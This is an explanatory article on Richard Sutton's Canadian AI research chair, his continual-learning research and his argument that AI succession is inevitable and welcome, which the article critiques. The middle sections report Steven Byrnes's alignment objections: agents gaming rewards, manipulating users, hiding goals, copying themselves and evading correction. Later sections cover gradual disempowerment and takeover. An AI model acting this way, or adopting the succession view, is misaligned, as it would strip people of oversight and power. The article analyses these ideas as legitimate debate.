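# Richard Sutton's Canada CIFAR AI Chair and his case for AI succession

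## What the chair is and what Sutton receives

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A program that learns chess this way plays games and adjusts its play according to whether it wins or loses. Sutton and Andrew Barto, his former supervisor at the University of Massachusetts, shared the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for laying the foundations of the method. Since January 2021 Sutton has also held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a five-year, renewable research award that the Canadian government pays for. It goes to researchers affiliated with one of the country's three national AI institutes, in Sutton's case the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). The Canadian Institute for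 Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, runs the programme for the government.

Sutton's chair draws notice outside Canadian universities mainly because of his unusual views about where AI leads. He expects superintelligence, an intelligence well above the human level across most abilities. He argues that AIs or AI-augmented humans will inevitably replace present-day humanity in the leading role, which he calls succession, and that people should welcome this. Many other researchers regard the same prospect as a danger and put their hopes in alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023), published two years into his chair, reported that he suggested fears of human extinction from AI are unfounded. Canadian taxpayers therefore help pay for the research of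 someone who welcomes an outcome that others want to prevent. The rules of the award determine how much they pay and for what.

### How the money and the names travel

The chairs date from the 2017 federal budget, which provided $125 million to set up the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a national plan for AI research and talent. (Sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) The fullest account of that first phase comes from the federal department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED, 2022), which funds CIFAR and must evaluate the spending every five years. ISED put the chairs' share at $86.5 million, or 69%. The 2021 budget added a second phase of $443.8 million over ten years, including $162.2 million to attract and keep academic talent.

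The federal money reaches professors indirectly. The department has a contribution agreement with CIFAR, which has funding agreements with the three institutes: Amii, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. In the first phase, 93% of the strategy's money went to the institutes, and CIFAR kept 7% for administration, coordination and a programme on AI and society.

Only the institutes may nominate, so a university that wants a chair for one of its professors must first persuade an institute. CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page from September 2018, required nominees to be leaders in AI research, or early-career researchers with the potential to become leaders, and to have strengths that matched the nominating institute's research priorities. An International Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the nominations and makes recommendations to CIFAR's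 board, according to Davidson (2019), in *CIFAR expands Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program to 46*. The appointment lasts five years.

The committee had eight members in September 2018, most of them from large universities and technology companies. Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton, chaired it. Its members included Yann LeCun of Facebook and Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The membership may well have changed by the time the committee considered Sutton.

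Amii had to choose Sutton before CIFAR could. He is Amii's chief scientific adviser, so the institute put forward its own most senior scientist. This is somewhat odd, but given the conditions it would have been stranger to leave him out, and an outside committee checks the institutes' choices.

### What a chair pays for

The chair is an award that Sutton receives on top of his post as a professor at the University of Alberta. The agreements between CIFAR and the institutes allow spending on graduate students, a salary supplement for the chairholder, administrative costs, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED's evaluators examined one unnamed institute's spending from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% went to salary and training for graduate students and 40% to the salary supplement.

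At that institute, 40% of the money went towards the professors' own pay, which is easy to miss because CIFAR and the chairholders talk mostly about students. The split at Amii could be quite different, and so could Sutton's.

Chairholders can choose what subjects to research, provided their spending falls within the four categories. Liam Paull, who holds a chair in Montreal and works on robotics, called the funds "unrestricted" when Brooks (2025), in *Advancing AI research in Canada*, asked chairholders what the money had done for them. He was talking about the freedom to explore ideas, as the agreements do limit the kinds of spending. People whom federal evaluators interviewed for ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) also valued five years of "stable and flexible" money because it let researchers change direction quickly, and they gave a move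 into AI safety as an example.

CIFAR also offers project grants. The University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants* describes grants of up to $50,000 a year for up to two years. Applicants must propose a collaboration between researchers at different institutions who have not worked together before. These grants fund a particular piece of work, while a chair supports a researcher on the strength of their record and leaves most of the choice of work to them.

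The chair pays for future research and is not a prize, though news stories about Sutton often mention it alongside the Turing Award. Davidson (2025), in *Rich Sutton honoured with Turing Award for major contributions to AI*, reported that Sutton and Barto jointly won that award, which is worth US$1 million. It honours work they began in the 1980s.

Sutton's chair belongs to CIFAR's general talent programme. CIFAR gives grants for AI safety through a separate programme, the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program. Two chairholders, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, direct that programme, and CIFAR's directory of chairs lists this role separately from their chairs. The 2018 conditions for a chair concern a nominee's standing in the field and fit with the institute. They do not require work on safety or mention a nominee's opinions about the future of AI.

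In a survey for the 2025 evaluation, 42% of the chairholders who responded told ISED that their research would not have happened without CIFAR's support, and about half said that its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. These figures are probably high, because people have a reason to speak well of their own funding. Most chairholders also have other public money. In the survey for the 2022 evaluation, 43 of 51 respondents from the AI strategy (84%) reported funding from the federal granting councils, the main source of research grants in Canada.

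### Sutton's appointments

Alberta funded Sutton's research long before the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs existed. He moved to Edmonton in 2003, during a lean period for AI, and took up a chair from iCORE, a provincial research funder. iCORE's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence* reports funding of $600,000 a year for five years, or $3 million, towards a programme with a budget of $6.75 million. The university added about $540,000 a year. iCORE described its share as roughly half, though it works out at 44%. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, he launched the $6.75 million programme and founded the university's Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence lab.

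Sutton held the provincial chair, first under iCORE and then under its successor, until 2018, according to the University of Alberta's *U of A computing science professor & Amii fellow*. Alberta Innovates, the province's current research agency, lists Strategic Research Chair funding for him among its contributions to AI in Edmonton. It says it has provided $42 million in support to Amii and Amii's predecessor since 2002, but gives no separate figure for Sutton.

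On 3 December 2018 CIFAR named its first 29 chairs, and Sutton was not among them. The four at Amii were Angel Chang, Alona Fyshe, Martha White and James Wright. About half of the 29 were taking up their first faculty positions in Canada (CIFAR, 2018). Sutton had been in Edmonton for fifteen years and was helping to run a DeepMind laboratory there. Neither CIFAR nor Amii gave a reason for his absence, so any link to these facts is conjecture. The programme was open to established researchers from the start.

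CIFAR appointed Sutton on 19 January 2021 as one of 29 new chairs, the same number as in 2018. Fifteen of them were at Amii, and the round took the national total past 100. Amii (2021) introduced Sutton's research under the heading "Learning from experience" and listed his post at DeepMind next to his professorship. The federal government classifies chairholders as either recruited to Canada or retained there. By the end of March 2021, 55 had been recruited and 50 retained. Sutton, a Canadian citizen since 2015, plainly belongs in the retained group.

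CIFAR renewed Sutton's chair on 21 May 2026, in a round of 42 chairs that brought the programme's total to 143. On the same day it renewed the chairs of seven of the other Amii researchers from the January 2021 round, including Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, who had led the DeepMind laboratory with him.

Sutton's chair was one of those renewed in the May round, though reports disagree on how many chairs were new and how many were renewed. Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, printed every name, and the names add up to 22 new chairs and 20 renewals. BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* reports 20 new and 22 renewed. The difference probably arose because CIFAR listed Amii's 20 newcomers under "New Appointments" but the Vector Institute's two under "Nominations". Anyone who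 counted only the first heading would get 20 and assume that the other 22 were renewals.

Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, wrote that the May batch's five-year terms run to 2031, when the programme's ten-year funding cycle ends. In the same article, Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, said that all current chairs have funding until at least March 2027. Both statements can be true if 2031 applies to the 42 chairs in the May round, including Sutton's, and March 2027 is the minimum for all 143, many of which began earlier. The May round used the last $24 million of CIFAR's $162.2 million, leaving nothing to renew the older chairs as they expired, and Strome's point was that an extension within the fiscal year would arrive in time. A few weeks later the government promised to expand the programme to nearly 200 chairs, according to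 University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*.

### How much Sutton gets

Neither CIFAR nor Amii has published an amount for Sutton for either term. They have published totals for whole rounds, and dividing each total by the number of chairs in that round gives an average per chair.

| Award | Total | Chairs | Average per chair | Average per year over five years |
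|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort, December 2018 | $30 million | 29 | $1.03 million | $207,000 |
| Round of May 2026 | $24 million | 42 | $571,000 | $114,000 |
| Sutton's iCORE chair | $3 million | 1 | $3 million | $600,000 |

Only the last row is a figure for Sutton himself. The first row is an average for a cohort that did not include him, and it is slightly too high even for them. In April 2019 Davidson put the value of a chair at "up to $1 million", and an average cannot exceed the maximum, so the $30 million was either rounded or covered something besides the chairs' own grants.

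A somewhat better estimate is possible for Sutton's first term. The first phase set aside $86.5 million for chairs, and 105 people held one in March 2021, two months after his appointment. That averages about $824,000 each, assuming the budget covered their full terms.

The second row includes Sutton, but it mixes 22 newcomers with 20 renewals, and CIFAR may well pay the two groups differently. The phrase "up to" also suggests that chairs were not all worth the same in the early years. There is no evidence that a Turing Award winner would get the most, or that a professor with company income would need the least. The fall in the average from over $1 million to $571,000 has no public explanation.

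As a rough estimate, if Sutton received the average both times, his two terms would come to about $1.4 million over ten years. If his $114,000 a year were divided as chair funding was at the institute the federal evaluators examined, about $48,000 would go to graduate students and $46,000 to his own pay. That would support a student or two and be a decent supplement to a professor's salary, but it would not fund a laboratory of any size. In the 2000s, Alberta gave him more than five times as much per year, before adjusting for inflation.

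## The research the chair supports and Sutton's company posts

The chair helps pay for research on how a machine can learn continually from what happens to it, without a teacher, which Sutton has worked on since the 1980s. Most AI companies have instead built their systems on huge collections of human writing. Sutton thinks that approach will stop yielding progress, and he has pursued his alternative at the university and at a series of companies.

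### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton's best-known contribution is temporal-difference learning, which he published in 1988. It addresses the problem that rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A backgammon player, for example, finds out who won only at the end, dozens of moves after the decisions that mattered. With Sutton's method, a program revises its estimate for each position as soon as it has an estimate for the next one, instead of waiting for the result of the game. The later estimate is usually better because it is made closer to the outcome.

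Suppose a program values its current position at 0.5, meaning the total reward it expects from there on. It makes a move, receives no reward, and values the new position at 0.8. The program counts later rewards for a little less than immediate ones, so it multiplies 0.8 by a discount of 0.9 and gets 0.72. The old estimate was too low by 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. One move is weak evidence, so the program corrects only a tenth of the error (the step size is 0.1), and the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. In symbols, with V for the estimate, s and s′ for the old and new positions, r for the reward, γ for the discount and α for the step size:

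V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads backwards from the final positions to the early ones. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, credit the method with leading to superhuman play in backgammon. The method needs no human examples, and an agent (a system that senses its surroundings and acts in them to reach a goal) can use it at every moment while it runs.

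### Why Sutton wants learning never to stop

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do most of their learning before anyone uses them. Developers train them on text and then freeze the weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds. Sutton considers this a basic defect. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he complained that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning" because all learning was continual.

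His main reason is what he and Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student, call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents, so no agent can have a perfect model of it. An agent has to rely on approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world it is in, so it must adjust when it moves or its surroundings change. A robot, for example, must adjust as its motors wear, because nobody can predict the wear exactly.

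The interviewers pressed them on self-driving cars, which some companies train largely in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators, find out where they differed from reality and fix them. He wants the agent itself to learn a model of the world, plan with it and correct it when its predictions fail. Sutton went further and called relying on synthetic data "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny next to the real world. That seems too strong, since a simulator can be wrong in many ways and still be worth training in, as Javed conceded.

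The hypothesis is a good reason for a system to keep adapting, but it doesn't establish how the system should do so. One interviewer pointed out that chatbots already remember things about their users and learn within a conversation. Sutton answered that their weights never change. How much that matters depends on how well a system can adapt using only notes and context, which can't be inferred from the size of the world.

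In 2022 Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski turned these ideas into a research agenda, the Alberta Plan. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) describes the plan's aim as long-lived agents that learn to predict and control what they sense in a vastly more complex world. The plan's twelve steps begin with simple continual learning and go on to prediction, control and planning. One of the last steps is an architecture called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving that runs for a while and then stops, such as walking to a door, and the knowledge consists largely of predictions about where options lead.

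An OaK agent would repeat a cycle. It picks out features of its experience that seem useful and makes bringing about each one a task. It learns an option for each task, learns to predict what follows from the option, and plans with those predictions. From planning, it learns which features were useful, and it builds new ones on top of them. No human supplies the concepts or the subgoals. Every stage relies on networks that can keep learning for a very long time, which standard networks do badly.

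### The plasticity experiment

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2024) provides the best-known evidence for this weakness. It reports on networks trained far longer than usual. Sutton was the last of its six authors. A network that loses plasticity gets worse at learning anything new, which is a separate fault from the already known tendency to forget old tasks while learning new ones.

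The main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team paired 1,000 classes from it, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the team trained the network on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except in the output layer, which was reset. The tasks did not get harder, so a lasting fall in the scores had to come from the network itself.

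Networks trained in the standard way scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they had declined badly at every learning speed the team reported, to around or below the level of a linear network, a much simpler model. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%.

The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with a widely used algorithm while the team changed the floor's friction every 2 million time steps. After the first change, its walking got worse and worse. The robot failed even when the friction stayed the same. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then got sharply worse, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps,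 which probably helps explain why the problem had received so little attention.

The team found that many units in the failing networks had gone dead, meaning they gave the same output whatever the input, so training could no longer change them. In many cases the weights had also grown large, and the units that still worked had come to duplicate one another.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of the network's initial randomness. The algorithm scores each hidden unit by its influence on the next layer, multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights and averaging over recent steps. Every so often, it resets the unit with the lowest score, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset does not disrupt what the network can already do. Because this also makes the unit's score zero,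 the algorithm protects it from another reset until it has had time to become useful. In a test on a different set of images, the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates. Networks with this change kept learning over 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the ant kept improving when the algorithm was combined with a slight penalty on large weights.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that the usual training method is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. But L2 regularization, an old technique that pulls weights towards zero without adding randomness, also kept networks learning on ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks, though it did less well on some other problems. The networks were small because a comparable study of language models would have cost far too much. The team expected only a modest benefit where a system learns a few new tasks after its main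 training, which is how companies usually adapt language models. The paper is strong evidence about small networks learning long sequences of tasks, but much weaker evidence about the chatbots that Sutton criticises.

Other researchers have since tested remedies and proposed new ones. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that several methods developed for other settings failed in agents that learn only from their current behaviour, while methods that pull the network back towards its initial condition worked fairly consistently. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2025) builds each layer from sines and cosines, which keeps the network trainable without resetting any units.

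The 2024 paper states that continual backpropagation in its current form does not tackle the forgetting of old tasks, because it scores units only by their usefulness for current data. The paper offers a longer-term score as one idea to try. Sutton has since become more confident, and in the Sequoia Capital interview he called forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm.

The chair helped pay for this work. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* acknowledges funding from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, DeepMind, Amii, CIFAR and the federal research council for science and engineering. It does not break down the funding by source, and Sutton's co-author Rupam Mahmood also held a chair (Amii, 2024).

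### Rewards and the alignment objection

A reinforcement-learning agent's goals depend heavily on its reward, so Sutton needs to explain where good rewards come from. Silver and Sutton criticise training an agent on people's judgements of its answers before anyone has seen the consequences, because such an agent cannot discover good ideas that its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from measured results such as exam marks, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels.

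Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network should translate a user's wishes into such a reward. If someone asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would then report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the combination. They call this bi-level optimisation, in which the agent pursues the measured signals while the system chooses among them to please the user.

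They discuss safety fairly briefly. They accept that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that machines which think in less human ways may be harder to interpret. But they also see three possible benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward by trial and error, for example before a machine told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which might slow AI's self-improvement. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

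Steven Byrnes, who researches alignment for this kind of agent, replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably be a learning agent of roughly the sort "The Era of Experience" describes, but he thinks the paper's reward design would make it dangerous.

Byrnes objects partly because an agent can score well without doing what anyone wanted. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker or force its user to exercise. Rewarding good user feedback does not help if the agent can get it by threatening or manipulating the user. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", and a clever way of choosing among them does not help if they are all bad.

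He also argues that the agent may not end up wanting the reward. Such agents plan with a learned estimate of what is good, as in temporal-difference learning, and the estimate can go wrong in unfamiliar situations. People who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts act on such an estimate, even though the drug would certainly deliver reward. An agent might likewise act to stop its programmers from changing its reward. The next update would correct a bad estimate, but it would come too late if the agent had already copied itself elsewhere.

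The dispute depends largely on whether people can still correct an agent after they discover that its reward is wrong. Silver and Sutton rely on gradual correction. Byrnes acknowledges that this works well with today's agents, but he expects it to fail when an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, perhaps by hiding what it wants. Byrnes has the stronger argument here, because Silver and Sutton do not explain why a very capable agent would let itself be corrected. His prediction that any such agent would only be pretending to be kind is harder to establish. It assumes that nothing in the agent's training would give it real concern for people, yet he thinks there is probably some reward and training environment that would.

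Sutton responded on X by 25 April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. The exchange did not change Byrnes's mind, and in June he restated the problem in *Foom & Doom 2*, stressing that programmers have to write reward functions in code and cannot just describe what they want in ordinary language.

### Company posts beside the chair

Sutton has worked with companies for nearly all the time he has held the chair. He helped lead DeepMind's laboratory in Edmonton from 2017 until the company closed it in 2023. On 25 September that year he announced a partnership with Keen Technologies, a Texas company founded by John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*. Keen is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Sutton and Carmack aimed for "a genuine AI prototype by 2030". Keen had raised $20 million in its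 first funding round, roughly the cost of the whole May 2026 round of chairs.

Amii said at the time that Sutton would keep his chair, his professorship and his post as its chief scientific adviser. It also said his work with Keen would advance research priorities he had already announced, and pointed to the Alberta Plan. The public and private work therefore overlapped by design, so outsiders can't easily tell whose money paid for a given idea. The plasticity research, at least, began before the partnership with Keen, since the first version of the paper came out three months earlier. The version *Nature* published the following year declares no competing interests.

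Sutton left Keen in July 2026, less than two months after CIFAR renewed his chair, to found a company called Oak Lab with Javed. He explained that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas", according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). He still spoke well of Carmack and Keen. Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Its algorithms learn from events as they happen, without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). The company's business plan is based on the big world hypothesis, and Sutton has an obvious financial interest in it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he mentioned that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing. The firm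 had already backed Keen.

He has a non-profit outlet as well, the Openmind Research Institute, which he helped to found to support basic AI research.

A chair does not rule out work for a company. CIFAR appointed Sutton while he was at DeepMind and renewed his chair while he was at Keen. The University of Alberta requires professors to report outside work and possible conflicts of interest. Sutton's case is not unusual among chairholders. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who holds a chair through the Vector Institute, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build AI that can improve itself.

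## Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable and welcome

Sutton claims that succession will happen and that people should be glad about it. Neither claim implies the other, since someone could be sure that succession is coming and still dread it, or like the idea but doubt that it will ever happen. Sutton usually presents the claims together, though, and the first gives the second some support, because there is little point in resisting something nobody can stop.

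### How his view developed

Sutton has made versions of this case for more than ten years. In *Creating Human-level AI*, his slides for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. He said then that human-level AI was not inevitable, because humanity might destroy itself first. If anything, he underestimated the pace of progress. He projected that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

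Sutton ended the talk with what he called the hard problem, sharing power. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He said that many people at the conference were trying to make slavery work, and that superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He advised those people to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their "circle of empathy".

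His definition doesn't cover most of what alignment researchers are trying to do, which is to build systems that help willingly and so aren't working against their will. One can still ask whether it is right to create a being that wants to serve. But the warning about adversaries applies to holding a hostile superintelligence by force, and is a good reason not to create one.

Sutton was blunter in other talks. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it was "so bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. It also quotes "AI Succession", his July 2023 keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, in which he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The keynote is on YouTube, and Sutton's list of talks,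 reproduced in the Korean blog post *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, dates it to 7 July.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, came away from the recording with a milder impression. He wrote in *Import AI 340* that Sutton did not claim machines would kill people, and that Sutton expected humanity to get a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully. The two accounts are compatible, because Sutton thinks that AI could end humanity but that a gentler outcome is possible. He recommends accepting succession despite the risk.

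In Shanghai again in September 2025, he said that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether the fear is justified, and Sutton, who has since founded an AI company, has interests of his own. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 10 February, Sutton (2026) said that people can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. He told both audiences to embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

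### The four premises

Sutton set out his prediction most clearly in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. It has four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
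3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four and the conclusion, so Sutton did not have to defend them.

The first premise is true, but people can restrain a technology without a world government. Under a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In his 2015 slides, Sutton argues that AI offers too much value to too many independent actors for anyone to forbid or control it. This answer is convincing against a permanent ban, which would fail if developers succeeded even once. It is much weaker against a delay, or against rules on how companies build these systems.

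The number of independent actors also depends on the technology. If the most capable systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips, only a few organisations can build them, and governments can keep track of those organisations. Oak Lab's goal is an agent that runs on 20 watts, which would be far harder to police. Sutton's own research could therefore help make his first premise decisive.

His second and third premises are probably right. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who opposes succession, said in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that almost no one thinks it impossible for AI to exceed human capabilities. But the second premise is stronger than the prediction requires, because engineers can build a very capable system without understanding how it thinks, as they have with large language models. Sutton relies on that understanding later, when he argues that people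 should welcome their successors.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and Sutton offered Patel no argument for it. It is plausible across species, since people decide what happens to chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are stronger. It looks doubtful among people, because presidents and billionaires are rarely the cleverest people in their countries, and power depends heavily on offices, property, armies and allies.

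Sutton's definition of intelligence, taken from the computer scientist John McCarthy, gives the premise some support. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, very intelligent agents will be good at getting what they want, and money and power help with almost any goal. But much depends on what they want. A superintelligent system that wanted only to carry out its owners' instructions, and didn't mind if they switched it off, would add to its owners' power. Nobody knows how to build such a system reliably, and Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton's reward design would not produce one. His argument is a reason to expect trouble from that design, but it doesn't show that every design leads to succession.

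Competition might have the same effect even if no AI wanted power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies that keep close human oversight will lose business to those that let AI decide, and that states will face similar pressure from their rivals. This is a better argument for the fourth premise than any Sutton gave Patel, although Kulveit and colleagues regard the result as a catastrophe.

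Sutton called his premises "clear and sure to happen", and succession is inevitable only if they are nearly certain. Someone who gave each of the four premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put all four together at 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is high enough to take very seriously but well short of inevitable. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton and his fellow panellists at a June 2023 discussion in Toronto agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter.

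The conclusion also covers very different futures, because Sutton counts augmented humans as successors. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes his aim as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. If people with improved brains ran the world, they might keep much of what people now care about, while machines with unfamiliar goals might keep none of it. Including both futures makes the prediction more likely to be true, but it leaves open which one will happen, and people may still be able to influence that.

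James O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, warned in Noema magazine that people who accept artificial general intelligence as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built". He was mainly criticizing companies that predict superintelligence while trying to build it. His warning also applies to Sutton's argument, because its first premise is partly about what people will agree to do, and people are less likely to agree on restraint if they think it is hopeless.

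### Why he thinks people should welcome it

Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship isn't much comfort, because the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them.

In reply, Sutton said that most people already have little influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. He added that people's attitude to change depends on how good they think things are now, and he thinks things are "pretty bad". Patel then brought up the Bolshevik Revolution, arguing that a Russian in the early 1900s could agree that the tsar was ruling badly and still want to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

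Patel has the stronger argument in this exchange. Humanity's poor record is a reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that a particular successor would be better. And if most people have little influence now, they could reasonably want more instead of giving up what they have.

Sutton's next reason was modesty. He agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that it go the way one wants, and he expects such demands to cause conflict. He would rather people focus on their own goals and families, which they can control much better. But building superintelligence also imposes a choice on everyone else, perhaps more than any earlier technology did, even if its builders leave its values to chance.

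Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children. Parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, he said, but they can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that parents teach values anyway. Sutton largely accepted this and added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

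This condition brings him closer to his critics than his speeches suggest, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. If succession will happen whatever people want, those who object cannot refuse it. Perhaps he means that nobody should have to accept an implant or obey a machine. Even then, a series of voluntary choices could leave people with no real alternative, as when a firm hands its decisions to AI because its competitors have.

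Sutton also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed things. People, animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. The makers of a designed intelligence would understand it and could change it, and it could go on to design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

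The transition may well be as important as Sutton says, but it could still be terrible. His contrast between replication and design also fits poorly with his approach to AI. In his 2015 slides, he recommends designing only general principles and algorithms, and letting computation and data determine the rest. The designers of such a system would understand how it learns but might have little idea what it had learned. In that respect they would resemble parents, who, he says, make intelligent beings they don't understand.

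He also seems to assume that the successors would be conscious. Jacobin quotes him as saying that biological extinction is "not the point", because humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". But his four premises concern only intelligence, and a system could be very good at achieving goals without feeling anything. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared. Sutton's argument does not rule out such a future, which matters to anyone who cares about more than intelligence.

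### Decentralized cooperation

Sutton's political argument is that AIs don't need to share people's goals. He says people have different goals and mostly get along without a central authority to set a common purpose. He calls this decentralized cooperation and wants to extend it to AIs. In Los Angeles, he said people should avoid centralized control based on fear or safety. In Toronto, he suggested treating some AIs, though not self-driving vehicles, more like citizens than tools.

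Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage with him there, agreed with much of this. He said people who fear extinction from AI forget that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, according to Rifat, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

The historical claim is hard to accept, since humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, often without meaning to. In a keynote at the Upper Bound conference a month earlier, which the Korean blog post summarises, Sutton traced people's fear of AI to a long history of strong tribes enslaving or killing weak ones. He thinks people wrongly project this pattern onto AI. But his fourth premise predicts that the most intelligent agents will gain power, so he needs to explain what would stop them from using it as strong tribes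 did.

Human cooperation works partly because people need one another. A powerful person still needs farmers, doctors and soldiers, and even the strongest can't fight everyone. In his 2015 slides, Sutton acknowledges that relations with AIs would involve greater "asymmetries", and calls for social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure things work out well. His case for welcoming succession depends heavily on those mechanisms, but he doesn't describe any in the slides.

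### The same route as a catastrophe

*Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about what happens when people are no longer needed. One of its authors, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, as Sutton does. Like Sutton, he and his co-authors expect AI to take over more and more of the work and decisions that give people power. They think this could happen without a sudden takeover, and even if each AI system did what its users asked.

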